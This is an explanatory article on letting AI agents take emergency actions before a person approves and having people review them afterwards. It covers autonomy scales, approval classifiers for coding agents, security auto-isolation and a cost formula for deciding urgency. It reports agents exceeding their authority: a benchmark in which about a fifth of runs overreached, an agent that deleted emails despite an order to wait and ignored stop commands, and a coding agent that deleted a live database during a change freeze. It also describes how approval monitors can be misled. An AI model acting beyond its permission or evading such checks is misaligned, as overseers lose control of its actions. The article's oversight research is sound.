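# Acting First and Seeking Approval Later in AI Agent Oversight

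## What acting first and seeking approval later means

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using software tools, for example to run commands or send messages. The usual safeguard is prior approval, which means that a person consents before an action takes effect. Some researchers would relax that rule in urgent cases and let the agent act at once. A person would decide afterwards whether the action was justified, and either let it stand or reverse it. Such an action is called an emergency action, and the later decision is called a retroactive review.

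Suppose a company leaves an agent in charge of its servers overnight, and customer records start flowing from one server to an outside address that isn't in the company's documentation. It looks like a data leak. The agent messages the on-call engineer and then her manager, but neither answers. It can cut the server off from the network now or wait. If the leak is real, more records will be exposed each minute it waits. But if the transfer is a backup that somebody forgot to document, cutting the server off will take down a working service for no reason.

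Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, discusses almost exactly this case. He lists quarantining a machine that is leaking data among the decisions that come too fast for anyone to consult a person, and expects that a company requiring approval for each such step will eventually drop the requirement. Specialists also give high priority to the wider question of what agents may do and under whose rules. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society which work on AI security matters most. Permission frameworks for AI agents, meaning detailed rules for managing and auditing how agents interact with outside systems, ranked third in importance.

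### From asking every time to never asking

For almost fifty years, engineers have ranked the ways people and machines can share decisions. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) introduced the scale that later writers cite most, which has ten levels of automation. They studied remotely operated undersea vehicles, where time pressure was already a problem because some movements needed correcting faster than a picture could reach the operator and a command could travel back. Their original table ran to three pages. The one below condenses the short version in *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) and adds the server example.

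| Level | What the computer does | The server at 2 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Gives no help, or offers options, down to a single suggestion | The agent at most recommends cutting the server off; an engineer has to do it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | The agent waits for a yes |
| 6 | Allows a person limited time to veto, then acts | The agent announces the cut-off and goes ahead after, say, ten minutes of silence |
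| 7 | Acts, then always informs a person | The agent cuts the server off and leaves a message |
| 8–9 | Acts, and informs a person only on request or at its own choice | The engineer may learn of it from angry customers |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The agent cuts the server off and no engineer has any say |

Level 5 is prior approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an agent that pauses before a consequential action, presents the relevant information to a person, and resumes only on an explicit, recorded decision. Each request takes attention, so people who get too many start approving mechanically, but if the agent asks too seldom, a person gets involved only after an irreversible step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats the right balance as an open research question. In the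 2 a.m. example, the records keep flowing because nobody is there to give approval.

The veto window at level 6 works badly in this case because silence counts as consent. With everyone asleep, the agent still acts alone, but ten minutes later than it could have. Full autonomy, at level 10, removes both the delay and human oversight. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and measures, notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

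Level 7 comes closest to emergency action, but at that level the person only has to read a message about the cut-off. Emergency action also requires someone to rule on whether the cut-off was right, and requires a response if they decide it was wrong. It can also treat silence as refusal, so that if nobody approves the action by the deadline, the permission lapses and the company undoes the action. This default could reconnect a leaking server just because the manager was asleep, so the deadline has to fall at a time when someone can realistically meet it.

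The ten levels also leave out whether anyone can undo the action. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) separates this from the question of who must approve it. The designer chooses who must approve, but reversibility is a property of the action itself and depends on the tool and on how practical it is to roll the system back to its state before the action. Moving an agent from level 5 to level 7 does not make a deleted file any easier to recover. Newer scales can have the same gap. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks agents by the user's role, from operator to observer, and that ranking alone does not determine whether a mistake can be undone.

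Ghanem proposes that an accountable person decide in advance which actions the machine may take at speed. This class of actions, the "action envelope", includes only those that can be reversed within a time the organisation can tolerate. Isolating a live server qualifies only if automatic restoration exists and someone has tested it; otherwise a person must approve it. The approach overlaps heavily with emergency action, since a rule that permits urgent action also gives permission in advance. However, people audit only a sample of the actions taken inside an envelope and let the rest stand, whereas each emergency action stays provisional until someone has ruled on it.

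### The case for judging outcomes

Letting people act and checking afterwards is an older idea in computer security. Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, described an "optimistic" access system, which treats a user's access as legitimate and provides for audit and recovery when it is not. Povey complained that security systems rarely weigh the risk of refusing access. Peisert and Bishop (2010), in *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control*, start from the same problem, that too little access stops people doing their jobs while too much invites breaches. They set out to extend "break-the-glass" techniques, which let a user override a refusal in an emergency. Microsoft's *Retroactive security (slides)*, from a talk by the computer scientist Butler Lampson, opens with "Access control doesn't work" and recommends focusing on what happened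 rather than on the many things that might happen.

The work above concerned human users. *GOEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) appears to be the first paper to propose acting first and seeking approval later for agents built on language models. It calls approval in advance "pre-facto validation" and judgement of the result "post-facto validation". It argues that the second is often much easier because an agent's proposed action usually arrives as code, which is notoriously hard to understand. To approve the code in advance, a person has to work out what it would do, but once it has run they only have to compare the result with what they wanted.

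The paper's running example is an assistant with access to a user's email. The user asks it to send an important message to their boss, and the assistant sends a sensitive email to the wrong recipient. A user who would overlook the wrong address in a block of code will probably spot it in the sent folder, but only after the email has gone.

Patil and colleagues therefore add two safeguards. "Undo" reverses an action where possible, for example by deleting a Slack message. Where an action can't be reversed, "damage confinement" limits in advance how much harm the agent can do, for example by letting it read email but not send any. They treat these limits as a measure of the user's appetite for risk. A user might accept that a pizza will occasionally go to the wrong address but still keep the agent away from their bank account. They argue that running the agent in a sealed-off copy of the system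 would not be enough, because users often want the real system changed and because isolation cannot guarantee that the result matches the request. Their open-source program, GoEx, applies both safeguards to web services, databases and files. In the server example, damage confinement would mean letting the agent disconnect a server but not wipe it.

Patil and colleagues make a design argument. They did not test whether people are better at judging finished actions than proposed ones, and they call their own advocacy "somewhat philosophical". They write that it is probably better to taste a cake than to check its recipe, but that for an audit report it may be better to check the process than to judge the result.

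Reviewing an emergency action resembles the audit report case in many ways. In the morning the engineer can see that the server is off and the flow has stopped, but she has to decide whether the agent had good grounds to act at 2 a.m. The outcome is little help, because a cut-off may have been reasonable on the evidence even if it interrupted a harmless backup, or careless even if it stopped a thief. She also can't see any harm the action prevented. She needs an audit log, a record of what the agent did, when, on what grounds and with what effect, kept where the agent cannot alter it.

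GoEx was not designed around emergencies either. If results are easier to judge than code, this holds for routine cases as well as urgent ones, so the argument gives no reason to limit early action to emergencies. The paper therefore includes no test of urgency and no deadline for approval.

More recent experiments give its premise mixed support. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes left a defect that the supplied checks did not catch. Participants could read the finished code, run it and question the agent. They fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases, and in 34 of the 43 misses they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily noticed problems when the checks failed openly. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found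 that people who read a computer-using agent's step-by-step record missed small errors with large effects. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch agents' errors, so people need to supervise while the agent is running.

The premise looks sound for a misaddressed email but doubtful for a fault that nobody can see from outside. However, neither experiment compared review before an action with review after it, which is the comparison needed to support GoEx's premise. Ghanem makes a related but untested prediction that when agents take many actions, auditing a sample afterwards catches more errors than approving each one in advance.

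### Five working parts

A rule that lets an agent act first needs five parts, and a weakness in any one of them can spoil the rest.

- An urgency test sets out when the agent may skip prior approval. For the server, it has to distinguish a probable leak from an odd-looking backup, and an engineer who did not answer from one whom the agent barely tried to reach.

- A deadline limits how long the action may stand without a ruling. If it is too short, it runs out before anyone wakes up. If it is too long, the server stays off for weeks on the strength of one night's guess.

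- Undoing covers what happens after a refusal. The company can reconnect the server. It cannot serve the customers it turned away at 3 a.m., and for them it needs a compensating action, a new action that offsets one nobody can erase, such as a refund.

- Review puts the decision in front of a person who has the log, the time to read it and the authority to say no.

- Loss of gains takes away whatever the agent obtained without approval. Suppose that while tracing the leak it copied employees' private messages and gave itself an administrator's password. If the reviewer rejects those steps, the company deletes the copies, cancels the password and keeps later work from relying on either. Otherwise a rejected emergency still pays.

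### Surveillance law as evidence

Rules like these have governed surveillance for much longer than they have governed AI agents. For decades, US law has let officials begin some kinds of surveillance in an emergency and seek a judge's approval within a short fixed time. The law has a version of each of the five parts. As a penalty, courts generally bar prosecutors from proving guilt with evidence that police obtained through an unlawful search. Court rulings, official counts and inspectors' reports show how people behaved over many years when a rule allowed them to act first and justify themselves later.

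The comparison is weak where it depends on fear of consequences. An official who abuses an emergency power can lose a career or face punishment. Ghanem argues that expecting to answer for a choice disciplines people in advance, and that a system built to optimise a measured target has nobody inside it to discipline. If so, evidence that a penalty restrained police officers is weak evidence that it would restrain agents. A penalty might still work on the company that runs the agent, or on the agent itself if developers build it into training, but those mechanisms are different and need their own evidence.

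An AI agent's actions may be easier to reverse than police surveillance, because engineers can sometimes restore software to its earlier state, while investigators cannot unhear a private call. Ghanem recounts a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database despite an explicit freeze on changes, and a stored snapshot made it possible to recover the data. But a snapshot cannot retrieve an email that has been sent or customer records that a stranger has already copied, and an agent's operator is no more able than the police to undo harms of that kind.

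## Where AI agents already act before a person approves

Many AI agents already work without a person approving each step. Coding agents, which write and run software for developers, are the largest group. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Much of the published data on how people supervise coding agents comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code.

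An agent that acts without asking may or may not have permission to do so. If a developer switches off approval requests and the agent deletes a folder, it has broken no rule, even if the deletion is a disaster. It would have broken one if the developer had told it to wait. Figures on the permissions people grant indicate how far they trust agents, but not whether an agent would keep to an emergency rule, which still requires it to ask whenever the case isn't urgent. Evidence of whether agents would follow such a rule has to come from agents that lacked permission.

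### Why people stop reading approval requests

Claude Code used to ask its user, by default, before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests probably concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they do push back on some things. But people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, without having spotted any danger.

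A better test is whether people stop a dangerous command. Anthropic had a research vendor pay 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's automated checker blocked 937 of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after answering 50 or more requests.

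Some of that drop may be a selection effect, since people who click fast reach 50 requests sooner. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, and Anthropic was making the case for a product. Still, to match the checker, real developers would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as these testers did.

Many developers turn off some or all approval requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a request. Often the rule covered an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of internal users at OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". Ghanem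 expected companies to drop a rule that requires approval for every step, and individual developers are already skipping those approvals.

Experienced users are also more likely to let an agent act without approving each action first. In its autonomy study, Anthropic looked at people who had signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions gave the agent full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users interrupted the agent more often too, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions, where a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each action and instead step in when something goes wrong.

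That is plausible, but interruptions are an imprecise measure of oversight. A Claude model sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions are also unusually keen users, who may have trusted the agent more from the start. And interrupting only works if somebody is at the screen. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

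The stakes are usually low. Anthropic used Claude to classify the nearly one million tool calls in its wider sample. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 calls.

### A second model in place of the person

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced a setting that hands approvals to a second AI model, as Willison noted in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In August, Anthropic made the setting the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. OpenAI released a similar system, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April, but users have to turn it on because user review remains the default.

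Codex normally works inside a sandbox, which limits it to certain folders and restricts its network access. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that steps in only when the agent asks to leave the sandbox. Auto mode instead sorts actions by type.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What runs unchecked | Reading and searching files, edits inside the project folder, commands that a narrow user rule allows | Anything the sandbox permits |
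| What the second model judges | Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project | Requests to leave the sandbox, for example to reach the network |
| After a refusal | The agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way | The agent gets the reason and must find a safer way or ask the user |
| When the run stops | After 3 refusals in a row or 20 in a session, when the user takes over | After 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

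Auto mode's second model is a classifier that decides whether to allow or block each action. It makes a fast first pass that errs towards blocking, then reasons at more length about the actions it flagged. Anthropic gives it the user's messages and the agent's commands but removes the agent's explanations, so that the agent's arguments can't influence the decision. In one long session inside the company, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

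The classifier also has to determine what the user authorised. Under the rules in Anthropic's documentation, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. The default rules block sending private data outside the company even if the user asks for it.

Very few actions end in a refusal. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. After those refusals, the agent found a safer way four times and stopped to ask the user three times. Under manual approval, each of the 720 requests would have interrupted somebody.

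The checkers miss some cases of overreach. In Anthropic's test, its classifier let through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but read too much into something the user said earlier. OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach, and the company's testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

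Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Users chose their own mode, so the gap may partly reflect who uses auto mode and for what.

In both systems, a model checks each risky step before it happens, so neither amounts to emergency action. The closest match is auto mode, which lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without that check. Anthropic justifies this by saying that developers can review the edits through version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file. However, nobody is required to review them.

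Urgency isn't a reason to let an action go ahead either. The action has to look safe or be something the user asked for, and neither company lists the harm from waiting among its reviewer's criteria. An agent in auto mode that tried to cut off the leaking server at 2 a.m. would probably be refused, because the default rules block changes to shared resources that the agent didn't create. If no user was present, repeated refusals would end the run.

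### Security software that isolates first

Security teams have gone further in letting software act before a person approves, because an attacker can do a lot of damage while an analyst reads an alert. Microsoft Defender collects signals from a company's devices, accounts and email, and when they point to an attack in progress, it can cut off a device or disable an account before anyone reviews them. It is restricted to a fixed list of responses, so its actions are much more limited than a coding agent's.

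Microsoft requires 99% confidence for these actions, so at least 99 of every 100 times the software intervenes, the attack should be real. That figure doesn't measure how many attacks the software misses.

At QNET, a direct-selling company, a user opened a malicious file and set off two detectors. The software took 102 seconds to decide to isolate the machine and another 26 seconds to do it. Microsoft reports that no further malicious activity followed and that the machine was already contained when an analyst picked up the incident. However, Microsoft chose this example to promote a new feature, and nobody can know how far the attacker would have got without it.

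Defender comes closer to emergency action than the coding tools do. It acts because an attack is under way, it logs what it did, and the security team can undo every automatic action. Isolation also expires after a limited time, which works as a deadline. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains how an analyst can release a device or account after the investigation.

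But Defender doesn't require anyone to rule on whether the isolation was justified. If nobody reviews it, the isolation expires and a machine that may still be compromised goes back on the network. In certain conditions, an attacker could also use the new automatic function to disable all of a company's user accounts, according to a SANS Institute warning reported by CSO Online (2026). Isolation currently covers only workstations, so it would not have cut off the server at 2 a.m.

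### Sorting actions in advance

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, advises its customers to sort an agent's actions before the agent starts work. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sets out these tiers:

- Autonomous actions carry low risk and the company can reverse them, so the agent goes ahead.
- Notify actions carry medium risk. The agent goes ahead and an operator knows about it, much as at level 7 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale.
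- Approve actions carry high risk or are irreversible, so the agent waits for a person.

Cutting off a live server would probably fall into the approve tier. If the engineer doesn't answer, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back on a safe default, which is typically to block the action. This makes sense for a payment or a deletion, where waiting does little harm, but during a data leak, blocking the cutoff is the harmful choice. Sorting actions by risk and reversibility leaves out the harm caused by delay, which is the reason for an emergency rule.

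AWS warns against letting a language model alone decide how risky an action is, because hostile text in the material it reads could cause it to mark the action as safe. AWS wants fixed rules to make the final decision. Anthropic addresses the same danger by withholding web pages, files and other tool results from its classifier, whereas OpenAI's reviewer receives relevant tool results.

AWS advises limiting each standing approval to a specific command or resource and never issuing blanket ones, but many Claude Code users have written blanket rules.

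### How often agents exceed their authority

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often AI agents exceed their permissions. The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and UNC-Chapel Hill, collected 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions and expanded them into 286 tasks in areas such as office work, travel, finance and healthcare.

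Each task specified the user's instruction, what would count as finishing it, and one or more actions outside the agent's authority. A run counted as overreach if the agent took any of those actions, even if no harm followed. In one task, a user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent exceeds its authority by using the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, and then completes the task by reporting the correct fix.

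The team ran four models (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM 5.3) at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). This produced 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. Another model judged each run and agreed with a human annotator on overreach in 97 of 100 sampled cases.

| Runs compared | Share with overreach |
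|---|---|
| All runs | 19.2% |
| Lowest configuration (GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort) | 10.5% |
| Highest configuration (GLM 5.3, high effort) | 26.6% |
| Low and high reasoning effort | 19.3% and 19.1% |
| Forbidden action directly harmful, or not | 17.9% and 20.8% |
| Malicious instructions planted, or ordinary pressure | 17.6% and 23.5% |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing, or not | 14.0% and 21.6% |

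More reasoning made no overall difference, and configurations that finished more tasks were no better at staying within bounds. The gap between planted instructions and ordinary pressure is statistically significant (p = 0.002), but the gap between harmful and harmless actions could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

Ordinary pressure includes a vague request, an awkward approved procedure when an easier shortcut is available, or someone without authority insisting that a step is urgent. An emergency rule would make such insistence harder to handle, because the agent would have a real permission that it could misapply.

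Agents that consulted the user overreached less, and the association held after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. This doesn't prove that asking caused the difference, since agents may ask more often in tasks where the limits are easier to see. Agents do sometimes act first and ask later without anyone having allowed it. In 313 runs the agent both overreached and asked the user a question at some point, and in 214 of these every question came after the first unauthorised action, though some of the questions may have been about something else.

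The researchers built the tasks around situations that had tempted agents before, so the 19.2% figure is not the rate for everyday use. They also left out material that would reveal the limit, so much of the overreach probably came from misjudging an unstated limit rather than disobeying an instruction to ask first. The simulated user always answered, so the results don't show what agents do when nobody replies.

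### An order to wait that didn't hold

In Summer Yue's case, the agent did have an explicit order to wait. Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog essay that quotes her posts, reports that she connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email on 23 February 2026. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox.

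Her real inbox was much larger, and the agent started deleting messages. She told it to stop, but it carried on. She couldn't halt it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it. When she later asked whether it remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it."

The agent probably lost her instruction when it condensed a long history to fit the model's working memory. Its reply is poor evidence against this, because her question had just reminded it of the rule. Whatever the cause, the agent broke a rule to ask and then ignored an order to stop, even though nobody had given it permission to act first and nothing about the emails was urgent.

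A rule stated only in the conversation can be lost when part of the conversation is dropped. Anthropic's Claude Code lets users put the rule in its settings instead, and the program then requires approval before running a listed command. This protection also has gaps, since a rule for commands that begin with "git push" doesn't match the same command with an option inserted between the two words. Yue also needed a way to stop the agent remotely, as would an engineer who wakes at 3 a.m. to a message that an agent has begun shutting down servers.

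## Deciding when a case is urgent enough

At 2 a.m. the agent can't tell whether the outgoing records are a leak or a forgotten backup. It can only compare how much the company could lose if the agent waits with how much it could lose if the agent acts on a wrong guess.

### A rule for acting or asking

The comparison needs five quantities:

- p is the chance that the emergency is real.
- H is the harm from waiting if it is real.
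- r is the chance that engineers can fully undo a mistaken action.
- D is the damage if they can't.
- c is the disruption a mistake causes anyway, such as an hour of lost service.

If the agent waits, the company loses H when the leak is real and nothing when it is a backup, so the expected cost of waiting is pH. Now suppose the agent acts, and assume for the moment that acting stops a real leak completely. The company then loses only if the transfer was a backup, which has probability 1 − p. In that case it certainly suffers the disruption c, and with probability 1 − r it also suffers the damage D. Acting first is worth it when

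pH > (1 − p)[(1 − r)D + c]

Suppose an agent estimates a 0.6 chance of a leak. Waiting until morning would cost 100,000 dollars if the leak is real, so the expected cost of waiting is 60,000. If there is no leak, intervening would cost 5,000 in disruption, plus 400,000 if the action can't be undone. If engineers could undo the action 95% of the time, the expected cost of intervening by mistake is 0.4 × (20,000 + 5,000) = 10,000, so the agent should act. If they could undo it only half the time, that cost rises to 0.4 × (200,000 + 5,000) = 82,000, so the agent should ask first, even though the evidence of a leak is just as strong. With these figures, the agent should ask whenever the chance of undoing the action is below about 64%.

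Solving for p gives the confidence the agent needs before it acts. At r = 0.95 it needs to be only 20% sure, and at r = 0.5, 67% sure. An agent that estimates a 40% chance as 60% would still be right to take the reversible action. It has much less room for error with the less reversible action, where estimating a 60% chance as 70% would make it act when it shouldn't.

H covers only the harm that waiting adds, not the records already lost, so it depends on how soon somebody answers. Suppose the 100,000 builds up steadily over the six hours until the engineer wakes at 8 a.m. If she would pick up the phone within ten minutes, waiting for her would add about 2,800, and the agent should call her even though the leak is just as serious. At r = 0.95, the agent should act alone only if it expects to wait more than an hour.

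The formula leaves out the disruption from cutting off a server when the leak is real, but counting c in both cases only raises the right side from 10,000 to 13,000. A bigger problem is that the formula uses averages. It treats a 5% chance of losing 400,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of 20,000, which is reasonable for a large company but not for one that losing 400,000 would bankrupt.

### When software should ask first

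The underlying reasoning predates AI agents. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied it to LookOut, a Microsoft Research assistant for email and calendars. When a user opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages to estimate the probability that she wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked her, or filled in an appointment without asking.

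Horvitz gave a value to each of the four combinations of whether the software acts and whether the user wants the help. He then plotted the expected value of acting and of not acting against the probability that the user wants it. Both plots are straight lines, and the software should act when the probability is higher than the point where they cross. The server rule is the same calculation with different values. Acting on a real leak and leaving a backup alone both have a loss of zero, ignoring a real leak has a loss of H, and cutting off a backup has a loss of (1 − r)D + c.

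If the agent can also ask a person, there are two thresholds for how likely a problem must be. The agent does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one. The upper threshold depends on how long an answer takes. If the engineer would reply in ten minutes, the agent should act without asking only if it is at least 90% sure of a leak. If nobody will reply until morning, asking is no better than waiting, and the upper threshold drops to 20%.

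LookOut treated silence as a refusal. It waited for a time that depended on how likely the user was to want help, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. That does no harm when the worst mistake is an unwanted calendar window. LookOut's user was also sitting at the screen, and the uncertainty was about what she wanted. The company doesn't want a leak, so the server agent's uncertainty is about whether there is one. Horvitz describes the design but doesn't report testing it against simpler rules.

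### Taking a smaller step

If LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the user the whole week. Horvitz generalized this into the principle that software should prefer "doing less" and getting it right when it is uncertain, because that spares the user the considerable work of undoing a mistake. The same idea helps with the server. As a middle option between waiting and wiping the machine, the agent can isolate it, which leaves everything on the disk intact.

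Suppose wiping is the action with r = 0.5 and isolating the one with r = 0.95. Suppose also that isolating prevents only 90% of the harm, perhaps because it takes time to work.

| Choice | Loss if the leak is real | Average loss if it is a backup | Expected cost at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until morning | 100,000 | 0 | 60,000 |
| Wipe the server | 0 | 205,000 | 82,000 |
| Isolate the server | 10,000 | 25,000 | 16,000 |

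Isolation is easily the best option, and it would still be better than waiting if it prevented only a fifth of the harm. The table also understates the harm from wiping, which destroys data and evidence even when the leak is real.

A holding action also gives people time to decide what to do next. Once the server is off the network, each further hour of waiting does little harm, so the decision to wipe it is no longer urgent. The engineer can make it in the morning, with more information than the agent had.

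Holding actions aren't always better than waiting. If the server handled prescriptions for a hospital, cutting it off by mistake could be very disruptive, and waiting would be better if the disruption exceeded 115,000. Isolating one machine also achieves little if an intruder has already moved to another. The choice depends heavily on r, which varies with the tool and with what other people and systems do before anyone reverses the action.

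### Rules beforehand and penalties afterwards

A company also has to choose how much to settle in advance and how much to leave to later review. Accident law poses a similar choice between regulation, which sets standards people must meet before they act, and liability, which makes them pay afterward for the harm they cause. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four factors that should decide between them: who knows more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for the harm, whether it would face a lawsuit at all, and what each system costs to run.

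An AI agent's knowledge favours later review, because the agent can see the traffic at 2 a.m., while whoever wrote the rules months earlier could only guess at it. The chance of escaping a penalty is a reason against later review, because it weakens the threat of liability. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) models the expected penalty for causing harm as the chance of being sued multiplied by the harm or the party's total assets, whichever is smaller. Suppose a bad cut-off does 400,000 of damage, reviewers catch half of such mistakes, and the firm running the agent has only 100,000 to lose. The firm's expected penalty is 50,000, an eighth of the damage.

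Larger penalties can make up for weak detection. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) explains that if injurers pay only half the time, doubling the damages restores their incentive to take care. But doubling damages from 400,000 to 800,000 makes no difference to a firm that can pay only 100,000.

Regulation has a different weakness in Shavell's model. The regulator can't see each party's circumstances, so it sets one standard to suit the average risk. Low-risk parties take more care than they need to, and high-risk parties take too little. A list of permissions for agents has the same flaw. A flat ban on disconnecting servers protects the hospital, but it also stops an agent from disconnecting a leaking test machine that nobody would miss.

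Shavell concluded that combining a minimum standard with liability is generally best, unless liability is so weak that it adds nothing. The standard can then be looser than it would be on its own, because the threat of liability leads riskier parties to do more than the minimum. For an agent, this suggests a short list of forbidden actions, such as wiping a server, and a later review of everything else.

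The model leaves out the harm that delay can cause. Shavell's parties meet the standard before they start and lose nothing by doing so, but when an agent waits for approval, the leak continues. In an emergency, that harm strengthens the case for reviewing the action afterward. The model also assumes that whoever weighs the risk will pay for any harm, but an agent doesn't pay.

### Who decides that a case is urgent

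Letting the agent decide is the fastest option and draws on the most detail. But if the agent misreads a backup as an attack, the same error both prompts it to act and raises its estimate of p. Agents also went beyond their authority in about a fifth of the runs that Zhang and colleagues designed to tempt them to do so, so giving an agent sole power to declare emergencies looks unwise.

A separate checker helps only if its own errors are rare enough. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) works through an example in which OpenAI's GPT-4 judged 100 plans for rearranging blocks. It caught only seven of the 45 invalid plans and wrongly rejected one of the 55 valid ones. GPT-4 is an old model and current checkers do much better, as Anthropic's tests of its auto mode classifier showed, but a company would need to compare the bad plans any checker stops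 with the number of checks it runs and the good plans it rejects. In the same experiments, a conventional program that applied the rules of the puzzle exactly was far more useful. With its feedback, GPT-4's valid plans rose from 40 to 88 out of 100.

Nobody has a program that can determine exactly whether a case is urgent, but some parts of an emergency action can be checked exactly. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, built a verifier that inspects a shell command before it runs, looking for broken syntax, programs that don't exist and options the program doesn't accept. In a test, it caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10% of the valid ones, and each check typically took less than three milliseconds. When it skipped judging the most ambiguous options, false alarms fell to 7% and it caught just as many errors.

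Althoubi also tested edits to files, where mistakes can be much harder to notice. When an edit identified its target by line number and the file had since shifted by one line, the edit silently corrupted the file in 99.1% of trials. An agent changing a firewall's settings in a hurry could make this kind of mistake. The verifier can make a botched action less likely, but it doesn't check whether the change is a good idea or whether the leak is real.

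A third option is for people to list permitted actions in advance. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for such rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. In the paper's example, when the agent is about to transfer money, the program checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. Other possible responses are to stop the agent, make it re-examine its plan or carry out a preset action. In tests, the rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe code executions and added only milliseconds of delay. People may still need to write or correct the rules, because those that OpenAI's o1 model wrote for robots missed about 29% of the hazards.

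For the server, a rule could apply whenever the agent tries to disconnect a machine. If data is flowing to an unlisted address and two people have failed to answer for ten minutes, the rule would let the agent isolate the machine but do nothing stronger. However, no program can check for "an emergency" directly. Somebody has to translate the idea into signs that software can measure, and an emergency that nobody foresaw won't show those signs.

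These approaches work better together because each suits different parts of the formula. The company can estimate r, D and c during working hours, when it has time to test whether restoring a server works. It can then set a threshold for each action, such as 20% for isolation. Horvitz noted that designers or users can set such thresholds directly, without calculating expected values each time. The agent estimates p on the night, and a checker compares the agent's account with records the agent can't edit, such as the phone system's list of unanswered calls.

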